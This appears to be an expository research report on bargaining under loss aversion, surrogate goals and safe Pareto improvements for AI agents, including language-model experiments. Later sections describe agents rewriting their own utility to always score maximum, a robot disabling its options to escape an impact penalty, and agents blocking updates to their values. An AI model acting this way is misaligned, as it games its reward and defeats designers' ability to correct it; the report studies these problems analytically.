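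Failure can count as a loss even without a threat, if the parties have come to expect a deal. Shalev analyses this case using Nash's solution. He looks for expectations that come true and that neither party could profitably change in the other. (His coefficient of loss aversion is one less than λ.) When the parties split a fixed sum and get nothing if they fail, the first party's fraction is

λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂).

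An agent with λ = 2 therefore gets a third of the total from an opponent who isn't loss-averse, and one with the median λ of 2.25 gets about 31%. If both are equally loss-averse, they split the total equally. A more loss-averse agent finds failure worse compared with the deal it expects, so it concedes more to avoid it. Shalev gets the same result from a model in which the parties take turns making offers and each delay counts as a loss, so loss aversion acts like impatience.

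Many other divisions can also last for a while. If both parties have λ = 2, any split between 33–67 and 67–33 will persist once they both expect it. If they expect 60–40 and the second party persuades the first to expect only 55, Nash's solution moves to 55–45. The second party has gained 5 without changing the options or what happens if talks fail. Shalev cites Kahneman's suggestion that some of the messages negotiators send are attempts to lower the other side's expectations in this way. Shalev shows that if the parties bargain repeatedly and gradually lose the power to influence each other, their deals settle at the equal split.

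In later models, where a population of bargainers gradually settles on a convention, people who behave as prospect theory predicts get less than expected-utility maximisers if their outside options are poor, but can get more if those options are good.

### When attachment helps

Attachment to what one owns can have the opposite effect. People often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In *Learning to like what you have*, Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2005) argue that evolution favours this attachment because it improves a person's bargaining position in two-person trades, and they show that some of it survives in the long run under a general class of evolutionary processes.

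Suppose a seller owns a mug worth 10 to him, and a buyer values it at 30. Without loss aversion, Nash's solution sets the price at 20. If the seller weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and counts the mug as his, he won't sell for less than 20, so the price rises to 25.

The drawback is that the seller loses some trades. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 10 and 30. A seller without loss aversion always sells and gains 5 on average in plain value. A seller with λ = 2 sells only half the time but gains 6.25 on average. The best λ for him would be about 1.67, and above about 2.33 he would do worse than with no loss aversion. At λ = 2, buyers lose more than he gains. Their average gain falls from 5 to 1.25, and the two sides' combined gain falls from 10 to 7.5.

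Shalev reaches the opposite conclusion from Huck and colleagues, mainly because the agents in their models count different things as losses. In Shalev's model, the agent expects a deal, so failing to agree is a loss and the disagreement point looks worse. In Huck and colleagues' model, the agent is attached to its endowment and treats giving up the good as the loss, so keeping it looks better. The benefit of attachment also depends on the buyer recognising that the seller is attached. A buyer who thinks the seller would accept 10 will offer 20, and the seller either gains nothing from being attached or refuses a good offer.

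The same seller can move from one position to the other during a single negotiation. While he thinks of the mug as his, he wants at least 20 for it. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay 25, waits until the seller is counting on the money instead of the mug, and then lowers the offer. Backing out would now mean losing 25 and gaining a mug worth 10, which scores −40. Selling for 5 also scores −40, so he will accept any price above 5, half of what the mug is worth to him. His reservation value has fallen from 20 to 5 although the mug has not changed. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* points out that practical advice on negotiation often assumes preferences stay fixed during the talks.

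An agent can get the benefit of attachment without being loss-averse. If its owner publicly sets a minimum price of 16.67 for the mug and buyers believe the agent will stick to it, the agent gets the same prices as a seller with the best λ. The minimum also doesn't fall when the agent starts to expect a sale.

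## Changing the utility function to limit the damage from threats

Several proposals accept that threateners will sometimes carry out their threats, and try to reduce the harm when they do. The smallest change is to put a floor under the agent's utility, which affects only how the agent scores very bad outcomes. A surrogate goal gives the agent something new to care about, and a safe Pareto improvement changes how both parties bargain.

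### A floor under the utility function

Stuart Armstrong proposed a utility floor for an AI that maximises an unbounded utility function U. If U has no lower limit, an extorter can threaten unlimited losses and demand almost anything. Armstrong suggested finding a level that U would almost never fall below unless somebody deliberately pushed it lower, and counting every lower value as equal to that level.

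Suppose the agent's utility U is 100 by default and −1,000 in the worst outcome anyone could inflict. Without a floor, the agent would give up as much as 1,100 to prevent that outcome. With a floor at 0, the agent maximises max(U, 0) and would give up at most 100. Pushing U below 0 gives a threatener no extra leverage, so one that can choose how much harm to threaten has no reason to threaten anything worse than U = 0. If it carries out that threat, U falls by 100 instead of 1,100.

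The floor helps less if the threatener has only one weapon. If using it always takes U to −1,000, the agent still counts the harm as 100 and refuses a demand for 150, although a designer who cares about U would prefer that it meet the demand.

A drawback of the floor is that the agent becomes indifferent between outcomes below it. At −500 the agent still wants to climb above 0, but it doesn't mind falling to −1,000. Like the bidders in Hinnosaar's auction, it will also accept a small risk of a ruinous loss for too little in return. Suppose the agent is at 100 and somebody offers it 2 units to accept a 1% chance of ending up at −1,000. It values the deal at about 101 and accepts, although the average value of U falls to about 91. Armstrong assumes that U will almost never fall below the floor by chance, but this assumption fails if other people can sell the agent such risks.

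Armstrong's second version restores the correct order below the floor while keeping the floor as the lowest score. For example, the agent could score outcomes below 0 at 20 + U/100. An outcome of −100 then scores 19 and one of −1,000 scores 10, so the agent prefers the first. A threatener gets the most leverage by aiming for exactly 0. The drawback is that, near the floor, the agent prefers an outcome of −1, which scores 19.99, to an outcome of 5, which scores 5. Armstrong accepts this because the agent would almost certainly not end up near the floor by accident. However, a threatener might put it there on purpose, and the agent would then have a reason to make things slightly worse. This version also doesn't stop the agent from accepting the bad bet.

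A commenter objected that the agent could get the same protection without changing its values, by not letting its utility grow too high until it was sure the extorter couldn't ruin things. Armstrong replied that the designer wants an unlimited upside, and that capping utility would almost guarantee never getting more than the cap. This is a good reason not to limit the agent's success, but success still gives the extorter more to threaten. If the agent's default rises from 100 to 10,000 and the floor stays at 0, the extorter can threaten to take away 10,000 instead of 100.

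### Surrogate goals

A floor reduces what a threatener can gain, whereas a *surrogate goal* is meant to leave that gain unchanged but give the threatener a harmless target. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. The center is a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

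Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent that faces death threats from somebody who wants its money. The agent changes its utility function so that it also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The threatener can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Nobody dies if the agent refuses to pay and the threatener carries out this new threat.

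Bob could protect himself in the same way when Alice demands $1,000 and threatens to spend $500 on destroying his $10,000. Suppose an agent negotiates for Bob, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about losing the $10,000. Suppose also that the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time, and that Alice always carries out her threat if the agent refuses.

| | Agent pays (80%) | Agent refuses (20%) | Average |
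|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, using either threat | +$1,000 | −$500 | +$700 |
| Bob, if she threatens to press the button | −$1,000 | −$10,000 | −$2,800 |
| Bob, if she threatens to burn money | −$1,000 | $0 | −$800 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob $2,000 on average and costs Alice nothing. Bob still loses $800 on average, because his agent has to pay as often when Alice threatens to burn money as it did when she threatened to press the button. If it paid less often, she would go back to threatening to press the button. The saving is measured by what Bob originally cared about. The agent's new utility function counts the burnt money as a $10,000 loss, so the agent is no better off by that measure.

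In this example Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both earn her $700. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) suggests making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, the agent will then respond differently from how Bob wanted. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper instead. If the agent responds to Alice's threat to burn $490 exactly as it responds to the button threat, she saves $10 each time it refuses.

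### What a surrogate goal requires

The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with anything else the agent does. Platinum spheres of the exact size specified almost never occur, so preventing them ordinarily takes no effort. The agent could also object only to spheres that somebody makes to carry out a threat, but it would then have to tell threats from offers.

The surrogate goal should also be separate from the original goal. If an agent that wants to survive adopts "prevent murder" as its surrogate goal, a single death threat targets both. Even if the goals are separate, a threatener who wants more leverage might threaten both at once. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as disliking larger spheres more, so that a threatener can raise the stakes without threatening the original goal.

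A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice, the threatener, believes he has adopted it. If she thinks it is a bluff, she will threaten his original goal. An agent that has already adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because publicity invites threats, so it is easier to announce the change beforehand. Adopting a surrogate goal credibly may be easier for AI systems than for people, because a threatener might be able to simulate the agent, or its designers could include the surrogate goal from the start.

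Finally, the change should be *threatener-neutral*, meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. If it makes threats less attractive, threateners may punish the agent by targeting its original goals, to discourage others from making the same change. If it makes threats more attractive, the agent will face more of them. Armstrong's floor is not threatener-neutral because it reduces what threateners can demand, but a good surrogate goal should be.

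Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that when the agent doesn't know what each threat would cost the threatener, it is hard to stay neutral while also ensuring that threats target the surrogate goal. Suppose pressing the button costs every threatener $500, but carrying out the surrogate threat costs some of them $400 and others $600. If the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time, the second group earns an average of $700 from the button and $680 from the surrogate threat, so it keeps using the button. To make this group switch, the agent would have to give in to surrogate threats 81.25% of the time. But this would also raise the first group's average from $720 to $737.50, when it would have earned only $700 if the agent had never adopted a surrogate goal.

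A threat to kill Alice may also put pressure on her relatives. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, a threatener who wants to pressure them all at once may still prefer the death threat. The family could coordinate on one surrogate goal, but each member might then face threats meant for somebody else.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal of stopping people from burning money. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money that spreading them would have cost. They wanted each model to be as likely to give in to the surrogate threat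 as it had originally been to give in to the ordinary one.

Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. It then rewrites any such threat as the corresponding ordinary threat. Finally, it decides whether to give in, seeing only the rewritten version, so it can't discount the threat on the grounds that nobody would get hurt.

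They also tested whether the methods changed how the models responded to money being burned when nobody was making a threat. Across 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step procedure changed the probability that a model would act to save the money by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by slightly more than 5 points when the model could reason first and by more than 10 when it couldn't. The three-step procedure therefore had the best overall results. A program that translates threats before the model sees them can produce the same behaviour, so a surrogate goal does not have to be part of the model's values.

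The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. At first, some models tended never to give in to threats, while others gave in even to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts to get varied but sensible responses. More importantly, no real threatener took part, so the experiment tested whether models treat the two threats alike, but not whether doing so deflects threats.

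The scenarios also allowed only two responses, paying or refusing. A business facing a negative advertising campaign could instead run positive advertisements, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to someone burning money would be.

### Safe Pareto improvements

One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it is at least as good for everyone. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. A surrogate goal that works as intended is one example.

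Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can also send an army. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's payoff.

| With armies | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
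| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Without armies, the payoffs would be the same except that each country would get 1 if both demanded the desert. But neither country will disarm alone, because the other would invade.

The safe Pareto improvement is for both countries to tell their commissions to leave the armies at home, but to choose as if both demanding the desert were still worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, the result is the same as with armies.

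Suppose each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of this game. With armies, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country averages 0.75, compared with 1 under the new instructions. If both commissions were certain to demand the desert, each country would gain 4 from the new instructions. If they were certain to avoid a clash, each country would do equally well either way. The countries can therefore agree to the change without knowing how their commissions will bargain.

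Formally, let Π(G) be whatever outcome the delegates reach when they play game G. A new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty, for every player i,

where uᵢ is the player's original utility function. The comparison is with the delegates' default play, and nobody needs to know what that is. The parties also don't need to agree on what is fair, as they would to use Nash's solution. An agreement to toss a coin for the desert would be less safe, because a country that expected the other to back down would see it as a loss.

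Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. The second assumption could fail if a commission took the clash less seriously because it knew there would be no war. The three-step procedure avoids this problem in language models.

Each country must also instruct its commission to leave the army at home only if the other commission has matching instructions. Without this condition, one country could agree to the change and then invade.

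### Payments and outside bettors

Some games have no safe Pareto improvement of this kind. In Chicken, for example, the drivers may have no harmless version of a crash to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) gets around this by letting players pay each other or sell a contract to an outsider.

Suppose two drivers each choose to dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. They agree to write their choices on paper instead of driving at each other. Whatever they write, they then carry out a real outcome worth 6 to them in total. If both wrote "dare", they pay an outsider 24, which leaves them with −9 each, as if they had crashed. Otherwise, they pay each other so that each gets the payoff from the written choices.

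The drivers sell the right to the 24 before they write. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six, so both dare one time in 36, and the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If the outsider pays that much, the drivers' average total rises from 5.33 to 6. The payment doesn't change their incentives in the written game, because they keep it whatever they write.

The outsider must have no other influence on the drivers. The drivers also shouldn't see the price before they choose, since they would learn from it how likely the outsider thinks a crash is.

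Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods, but not the outside bettors, on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Written games with payments between the players produced safe Pareto improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. However, payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments could shift the gains from one player to the other.

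### When each party would agree

An agent might refuse to take part in an improvement that would benefit everyone if it worries that the others will bargain harder once they know it is willing to avoid conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) works out conditions under which each party prefers to take part.

In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant thinks the other will probably give way, so each insists on its own principal's favourite slot and they fail to agree.

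The assistants are programs that can read each other's code, so they could use *renegotiation programs* instead. Such a program first works out what the two original programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, each does what its original program would have done. If both assistants propose slot 3 as the fallback, each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

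Using a renegotiation program never makes a party worse off, as long as the other party doesn't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If the proposals match, both parties gain. Otherwise, the other party responds as it would have to the original program, so the outcome is the same. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that punishment is implausible because a renegotiation program treats a party that doesn't renegotiate exactly as the original program would have.

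The parties might still propose different improvements and end up with nothing. To prevent this, each program can list several outcomes it would accept and adjust the list to the other program. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, each party is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee everyone at least their worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, that is 1 each. An assistant can safely offer this much because the other party would have got 1 by giving way completely, so the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. The guarantee can't be higher in general, because two parties that each expect to win may refuse anything better for the other side.

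The proof assumes that the parties choose their programs independently and can check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. Real agents may commit one after another or know less about each other. For instance, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, a 2025 paper on safe Pareto improvements, relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also reports a flaw in the list-based procedure. The procedure offers the fallback even to a party that renegotiates more aggressively, which leaves that party little to lose by doing so. The offer could instead depend on how the other party behaves. The center expects this to work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

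### When protection raises demands

A safe Pareto improvement is safe relative to what the parties would have done by default, but expecting the improvement can lead them to change that default. Agents that expect protection from conflict may demand more, just as drivers with good insurance may take less care.

Suppose Aliceland knows that a clash will no longer lead to war, so it appoints a commission that always demands the desert. Bobbesia's commission doesn't know this and still demands the desert a quarter of the time.

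| | Aliceland's average | Bobbesia's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commissions, war possible | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary commissions, protected from war | 1 | 1 |
| Aliceland always demands, war possible | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Aliceland always demands, protected from war | 1.75 | 0.25 |

If war is possible, Aliceland gains nothing from appointing the aggressive commission, but with protection it gains 0.75. Bobbesia then averages 0.25, which is better than facing the same commission without protection but worse than the 0.75 it would have had if nobody had thought of protection.

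The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that Bobbesia could insist on before taking part. One is *participation independence*, which means that Aliceland's demands are the same as they would be if Bobbesia hadn't taken part. Bobbesia then gains by joining, because if it refused, it would face the same aggressive commission and war would still be possible.

*Foreknowledge independence* means that Aliceland's demands are the same as they would be if it had known in advance that Bobbesia wouldn't take part. The aggressive commission can pass the first test but fail this one, because Aliceland might have appointed an ordinary commission if it had known that war would remain possible. In the center's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't.

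It isn't settled which condition agents should require. Participation independence is enough in the setting DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, given their assumptions about beliefs. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence matters too, although the center says the argument for it is less clear. One reason to require it is that an agent that expects protection and raises its demands is more likely to come into conflict with agents that don't take part.

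When an AI adopts a surrogate goal matters because the timing can affect what it demands. If it adopts the goal before deciding what to demand, it still has something to lose from threats against the surrogate when it decides. If its designers set the demands first, knowing that later threats will be harmless to them, they have a reason to demand too much. Whether the AI would later want to keep the surrogate goal is a separate problem.

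Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. Two AIs might also each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either could check what the other had done.

The center plans to test whether language models recommend such hasty commitments or make clear mistakes about safe Pareto improvements. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, it has posted a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out next steps for the tests. In April 2026 the center said that, in its experience, models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when it gave them a lot of background.

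## Checking whether the agent would keep its reference point

A surrogate goal or a well-chosen reference point protects an agent only while the agent keeps it. An agent that can edit its own code or build a successor may choose not to keep it. A utility function is *reflectively stable* if an agent that has it would choose to keep it.

To test for this, suppose the agent is about to build a successor and can give it any utility function. Let u be the agent's present utility function, and let X(u′) be the outcome if the successor maximises u′. The agent passes if

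E[u(X(u))] ≥ E[u(X(u′))] for every alternative u′.

Both sides are scored with u, because the agent makes the choice before anything about it has changed.

### Why absolute utility usually passes

A successor with the same absolute utility will always pick whatever scores best by u, while a successor with any other goal will sometimes pick something worse. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that, if an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, would spend its future working against everything it now wants. His later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* makes the same point about a chess robot, which would resist being changed to want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

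Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. If an agent foresees how a change to itself would affect its later choices, and judges the results by its present utility, then every later version of it acts optimally by that original utility. The agent may still edit itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that do no harm by that utility. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), relied on the agent changing itself only when it strictly gained by doing so.

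An agent that judges by its present utility also needs to foresee that a change to its code will change what it does later. Otherwise, it sees no difference between keeping its goals and scrambling them, and it might damage itself by accident.

Even an agent with foresight would not keep some absolute utility functions. Omohundro lists three exceptions: a utility function that refers to itself, one that takes up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting part of it, and one that the agent can show to an opponent. In the last case, an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge so that others believe its threats.

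*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that some common ways of discounting future rewards also make an agent change its plans as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, and can have either 50 units in ten days or 80 units in twelve. Today these are worth about 4.5 and 6.2, so it plans to wait for the 80. On the tenth day they are worth 50 and about 27, so it takes the 50. Today's agent would give up some reward to prevent that switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a similar pattern in a person who always plans to save for retirement but always prefers one more small indulgence first. Discounting at a constant rate avoids the reversal, because a two-day delay then reduces a reward's value by the same factor whenever the delay occurs.

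The impatient agent measures delays from the present, which keeps moving. A reference point that follows an agent's holdings can make the agent disagree with its later self in the same way.

### Freezing a reference point that moves

The following calculations are original to this report. The status-quo version of the 1,000-unit agent counts losses double (λ = 2) and now has a reference point of 1,000. It expects its holdings to rise to 1,200 and its reference point to rise with them. Somebody will then offer it an even chance to win 150 or lose 100.

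The later agent will score the bet at −25 and refuse it, just as the agent does at 1,000. But the present agent measures the later outcomes from 1,000, so refusing gives a gain of 200, while accepting gives a gain of 350 or 100, which averages 225. It therefore values accepting at 25 more than refusing, and would give up as many as 25 of the later 1,200 units to bind its successor to accept. The simplest way to do this is to freeze the reference point at 1,000.

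The same thing happens if the agent expects to lose. Suppose its holdings will fall to 800 and the reference point will follow. The later agent again scores the bet at −25. Measured from 1,000, refusing scores −400 and accepting averages −350, so the present agent would again give up as many as 25 units to have the bet accepted.

With this value function, updating the reference point never makes the later agent accept a bet that the present agent would want it to refuse, because the later agent's kink is always at its current holdings, where it causes the most caution. Freezing the reference point therefore helps only by letting the agent accept good bets it would otherwise refuse.

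Freezing the reference point is more valuable when other people can move it. In the free trial, an agent that didn't count spending as a loss would pay up to 10 for a good before borrowing it and up to 20 afterwards. If the agent expects a seller to lend it the good and then charge 18, it expects to lose 8, because it currently values the good at 10. It would therefore pay up to 8 for a successor whose reference point ignores the loan.

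Once the agent has frozen its reference point, its utility is absolute. Reflection therefore pushes this kind of agent towards absolute utility, but the kink stays wherever the reference point was when the agent first learned to edit itself. If a swindler had persuaded the agent to treat 700 as normal just before then, that change would be permanent.

The closest published result concerns *value learning*, in which a designer wants the agent's utility function to improve as the agent learns more about what people want. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning works by changing the utility function, an agent that judges by its current utility function will want to stop learning. A designer may also want a reference point to update, since a fixed one can become outdated, and the agent would similarly have a reason to block that change.

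An agent can only freeze its reference point if it knows the reference point will move. *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point*, a study of investment, notes that most models assume investors foresee these changes, although evidence suggests they often don't. An investor who doesn't foresee them makes plans that they later abandon, and sees no need to commit to those plans in advance.

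Some people seem to want to be held to their plans. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, used brokerage records and experiments to compare people's plans for taking risks with what they did later. People planned to continue after gains and stop after losses, but in practice they stopped early after gains and kept taking risks after losses. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit to their original plan.

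We would expect people whose reference point has risen with their gains to cash in early. Chasing losses is harder to explain by a shift in reference point, because a lower reference point would have made the 1,000-unit agent more cautious. The reference points of people who chased losses may have lagged behind their losses, or there may have been another cause.

Probability weighting is one thing that can make an agent fail the test even after the agent has frozen its reference point. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) identifies it as the reason prospect-theory preferences are inconsistent over time. Ebert and Strack's gambler plans to leave the casino after a small loss but then stays, and would do this with any reference point.

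### Agents that care about the feeling of a gain

The freezing argument assumes that the agent judges its later holdings from today's reference point, but it might judge them some other way. The table, also original to this report, shows what the agent would do in the example where its holdings rise to 1,200.

| What the present agent tries to maximise | Its score for the later bet | What it does to its successor's reference point |
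|---|---|---|
| Final holdings, measured from today's reference point | +25 | Freezes it at 1,000 |
| The sum of all gains and losses, each measured from the holdings just before it | −25 | Lets it follow the holdings |
| The gain that its successor will register | −25 if the reference point is 1,200, +25 if it is 1,100 or lower | Lowers it as far as possible |

An agent that adds up its gains and losses step by step agrees with its successor's choices. It already expects a loss of 100 from a holding of 1,200 to count double, so it also wants the successor to refuse. It passes the test because its rule for scoring a whole history never changes, even though its reference point resets at every step.

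An agent that cares about the gain its successor will register wants to lower its expectations, not freeze them. It would accept a loss to do so, like the agent that would give up 300 units to have its baseline cut from 1,000 to 700.

An agent that also values the units themselves will give up fewer of them to lower its reference point, but it still has an incentive to lower it. Suppose the agent has 1,000 units and a reference point of 1,000, and its score is the number of units it has plus its gain over the reference point. Giving up p units to lower the reference point to 700 changes its score by 300 − 2p, so it would give up up to 150 units.

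This might be reasonable for a person who feels gains and losses, but it is dangerous in a machine built to do a job. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. They prove that it is optimal for such an agent to give itself a utility function that assigns the maximum score to everything. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type in a new utility function. It enters one that always gives the maximum score, and then has no reason to win at chess. An agent that judged the future by its present utility function would find the same bug but not use it, because the modified program would play worse chess.

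### Impact penalties that an agent wants to escape

Impact penalties can also make an agent's current goals conflict with those of its later self. Stuart Armstrong showed this for attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve auxiliary goals.

In his gridworld, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button eight steps away. The only auxiliary goal is to press a red button, which is worth γⁿ to a robot that could get there in n steps, where γ is the discount factor. A move that changes the distance from n to m therefore incurs a penalty of |γⁿ − γᵐ|. The direct route starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three steps of it and ends seven steps away again. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a total penalty of 2(γ³ − γ⁷). The robot could also take a 46-step detour that stays at least seven steps from the red button but goes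 as far as 30 steps away, for a penalty of 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Armstrong then lets the robot disable its own ability to move south for T turns. The red button lies to the south, so the robot needs at least T + 3 turns to reach it. The robot incurs a single penalty of γ⁷ − γ^(T+3). If T is large enough, it can walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because stepping east no longer affects how soon it could press the red one.

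Suppose γ is 0.8, the blue button is worth 10 and T is 12. The direct route then scores 1.68 − 0.60 = 1.07, and the detour scores about −0.42. If the robot disables the move south and then walks directly, it scores 1.68 − 0.17 = 1.50. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.43 of its score to restrict its own future choices.

People usually restrict their future choices to stop themselves from giving in to temptation. This robot was never going to go south, but it gives up that option because the penalty depends on what it *could* do.

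The problem appears with all three baselines, not only the stepwise inaction baseline, which resets at every step. In the other two, the imaginary robot stays where it started, seven steps from the red button. The real robot incurs a penalty whenever it is closer than that, and could avoid the penalty by making sure it can't reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong traces the problem to the penalty's dependence on the agent's own options. Attainable utility preservation measures how well the agent could do at each auxiliary goal if it tried its best, and the agent can change that measurement by restricting itself. If the penalty depended only on the state of the world and the baseline state, as a simple count of broken vases would, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would gain nothing by restricting itself.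 This holds for the stepwise baseline too, since that baseline depends only on the previous state. Relative reachability counts the states the agent could still reach, so it should have the same weakness as attainable utility preservation.

Armstrong adds that this depends on how one describes the situation. One could say that the robot has lost the ability to go south, or that it has entered a state in which trying to go south does nothing. On the second description, the robot is moving to a state it prefers rather than restricting its later choices, so it counts as consistent, even though it behaves in exactly the same way. Maximising a reward function therefore isn't enough to make an agent consistent in practice.

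Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, similarly commented that if the restriction is part of the environment, the penalty becomes an unintended reward for having fewer options. Turner agreed that Armstrong had found a key problem for measuring impact, and thought other baselines had it too. But he saw a possible benefit, because the restriction might lead the agent to gain power in one narrow way rather than in general.

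A commenter suggested having something outside the agent calculate the penalty as if the agent still had all its options. The robot would then gain nothing by disabling its move south. But the calculation has to ignore everything the agent says or does about its future choices, including a sincere promise never to use a particular option. Delegation raises the same problem, because a penalty based on what the agent can do doesn't cover what others can do for it.

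### Would exploitation push agents towards expected utility?

An agent might also change its utility function because others are taking advantage of it. Omohundro argues that competitors and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas an AI that improves itself will look for every weakness, fix any that are worth the effort, and so would end up maximising expected utility.

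The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that this would go so far. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If three directors rank three plans differently, the board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Either nobody exploits this or voting has advantages that outweigh the weakness. A weakness matters only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can. Such a person could usually use fraud or threats instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against those.

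Removing a weakness also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Maximising expected utility exactly can require more computation than any machine could manage, unless the agent uses a coarse description of the world.

The change can also look bad to the agent making it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without this cycle must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to give up C for A, which the present agent regards as paying to make things worse. Bales concludes that exploitation will probably push AI systems part of the way toward maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk.

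This objection is much weaker for an agent with a moving reference point. The 1,000-unit agent can judge every final outcome from its present reference point, so by its own standards it loses nothing by freezing that point, apart from the effort of making the change. It also has a reason to freeze it even without an exploiter. Nobody can money-pump this agent with swaps, but it would still pay 25 units to stop its successor from missing a good bet.

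Bales also points out that one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, which limits what the prediction means. Somebody who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back may value a banana most at one moment and a carrot at the next. Similarly, the agent that adds up its gains and losses is an expected-utility maximiser if an outcome includes the whole history of its holdings. To predict whether an agent will drop its reference point, one has to know what its utility function can depend on, which expected utility theory doesn't specify.

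### When other agents can see the utility function

The theorem by Everitt and colleagues assumes that an agent's changes to itself don't affect what it observes. This rules out other agents who notice a change and respond to it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider such responses in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They expect an artificial general intelligence to change its utility function only if the change would make it do better as measured by its old one. This will usually require that it cares how others treat it and that they can see at least part of its utility function.

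An agent can sometimes score higher on its old utility by giving that utility up. Even if the old version could take every action the new version would, it couldn't pass an inspection of what it wants. For example, if a villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything the agent values unless it wants something else, only a real change in what it wants will help.

Bargaining provides more ordinary cases. Suppose two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one can see that the other would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, it will probably accept $20. If both have changed their preferences in this way, neither gets anything.

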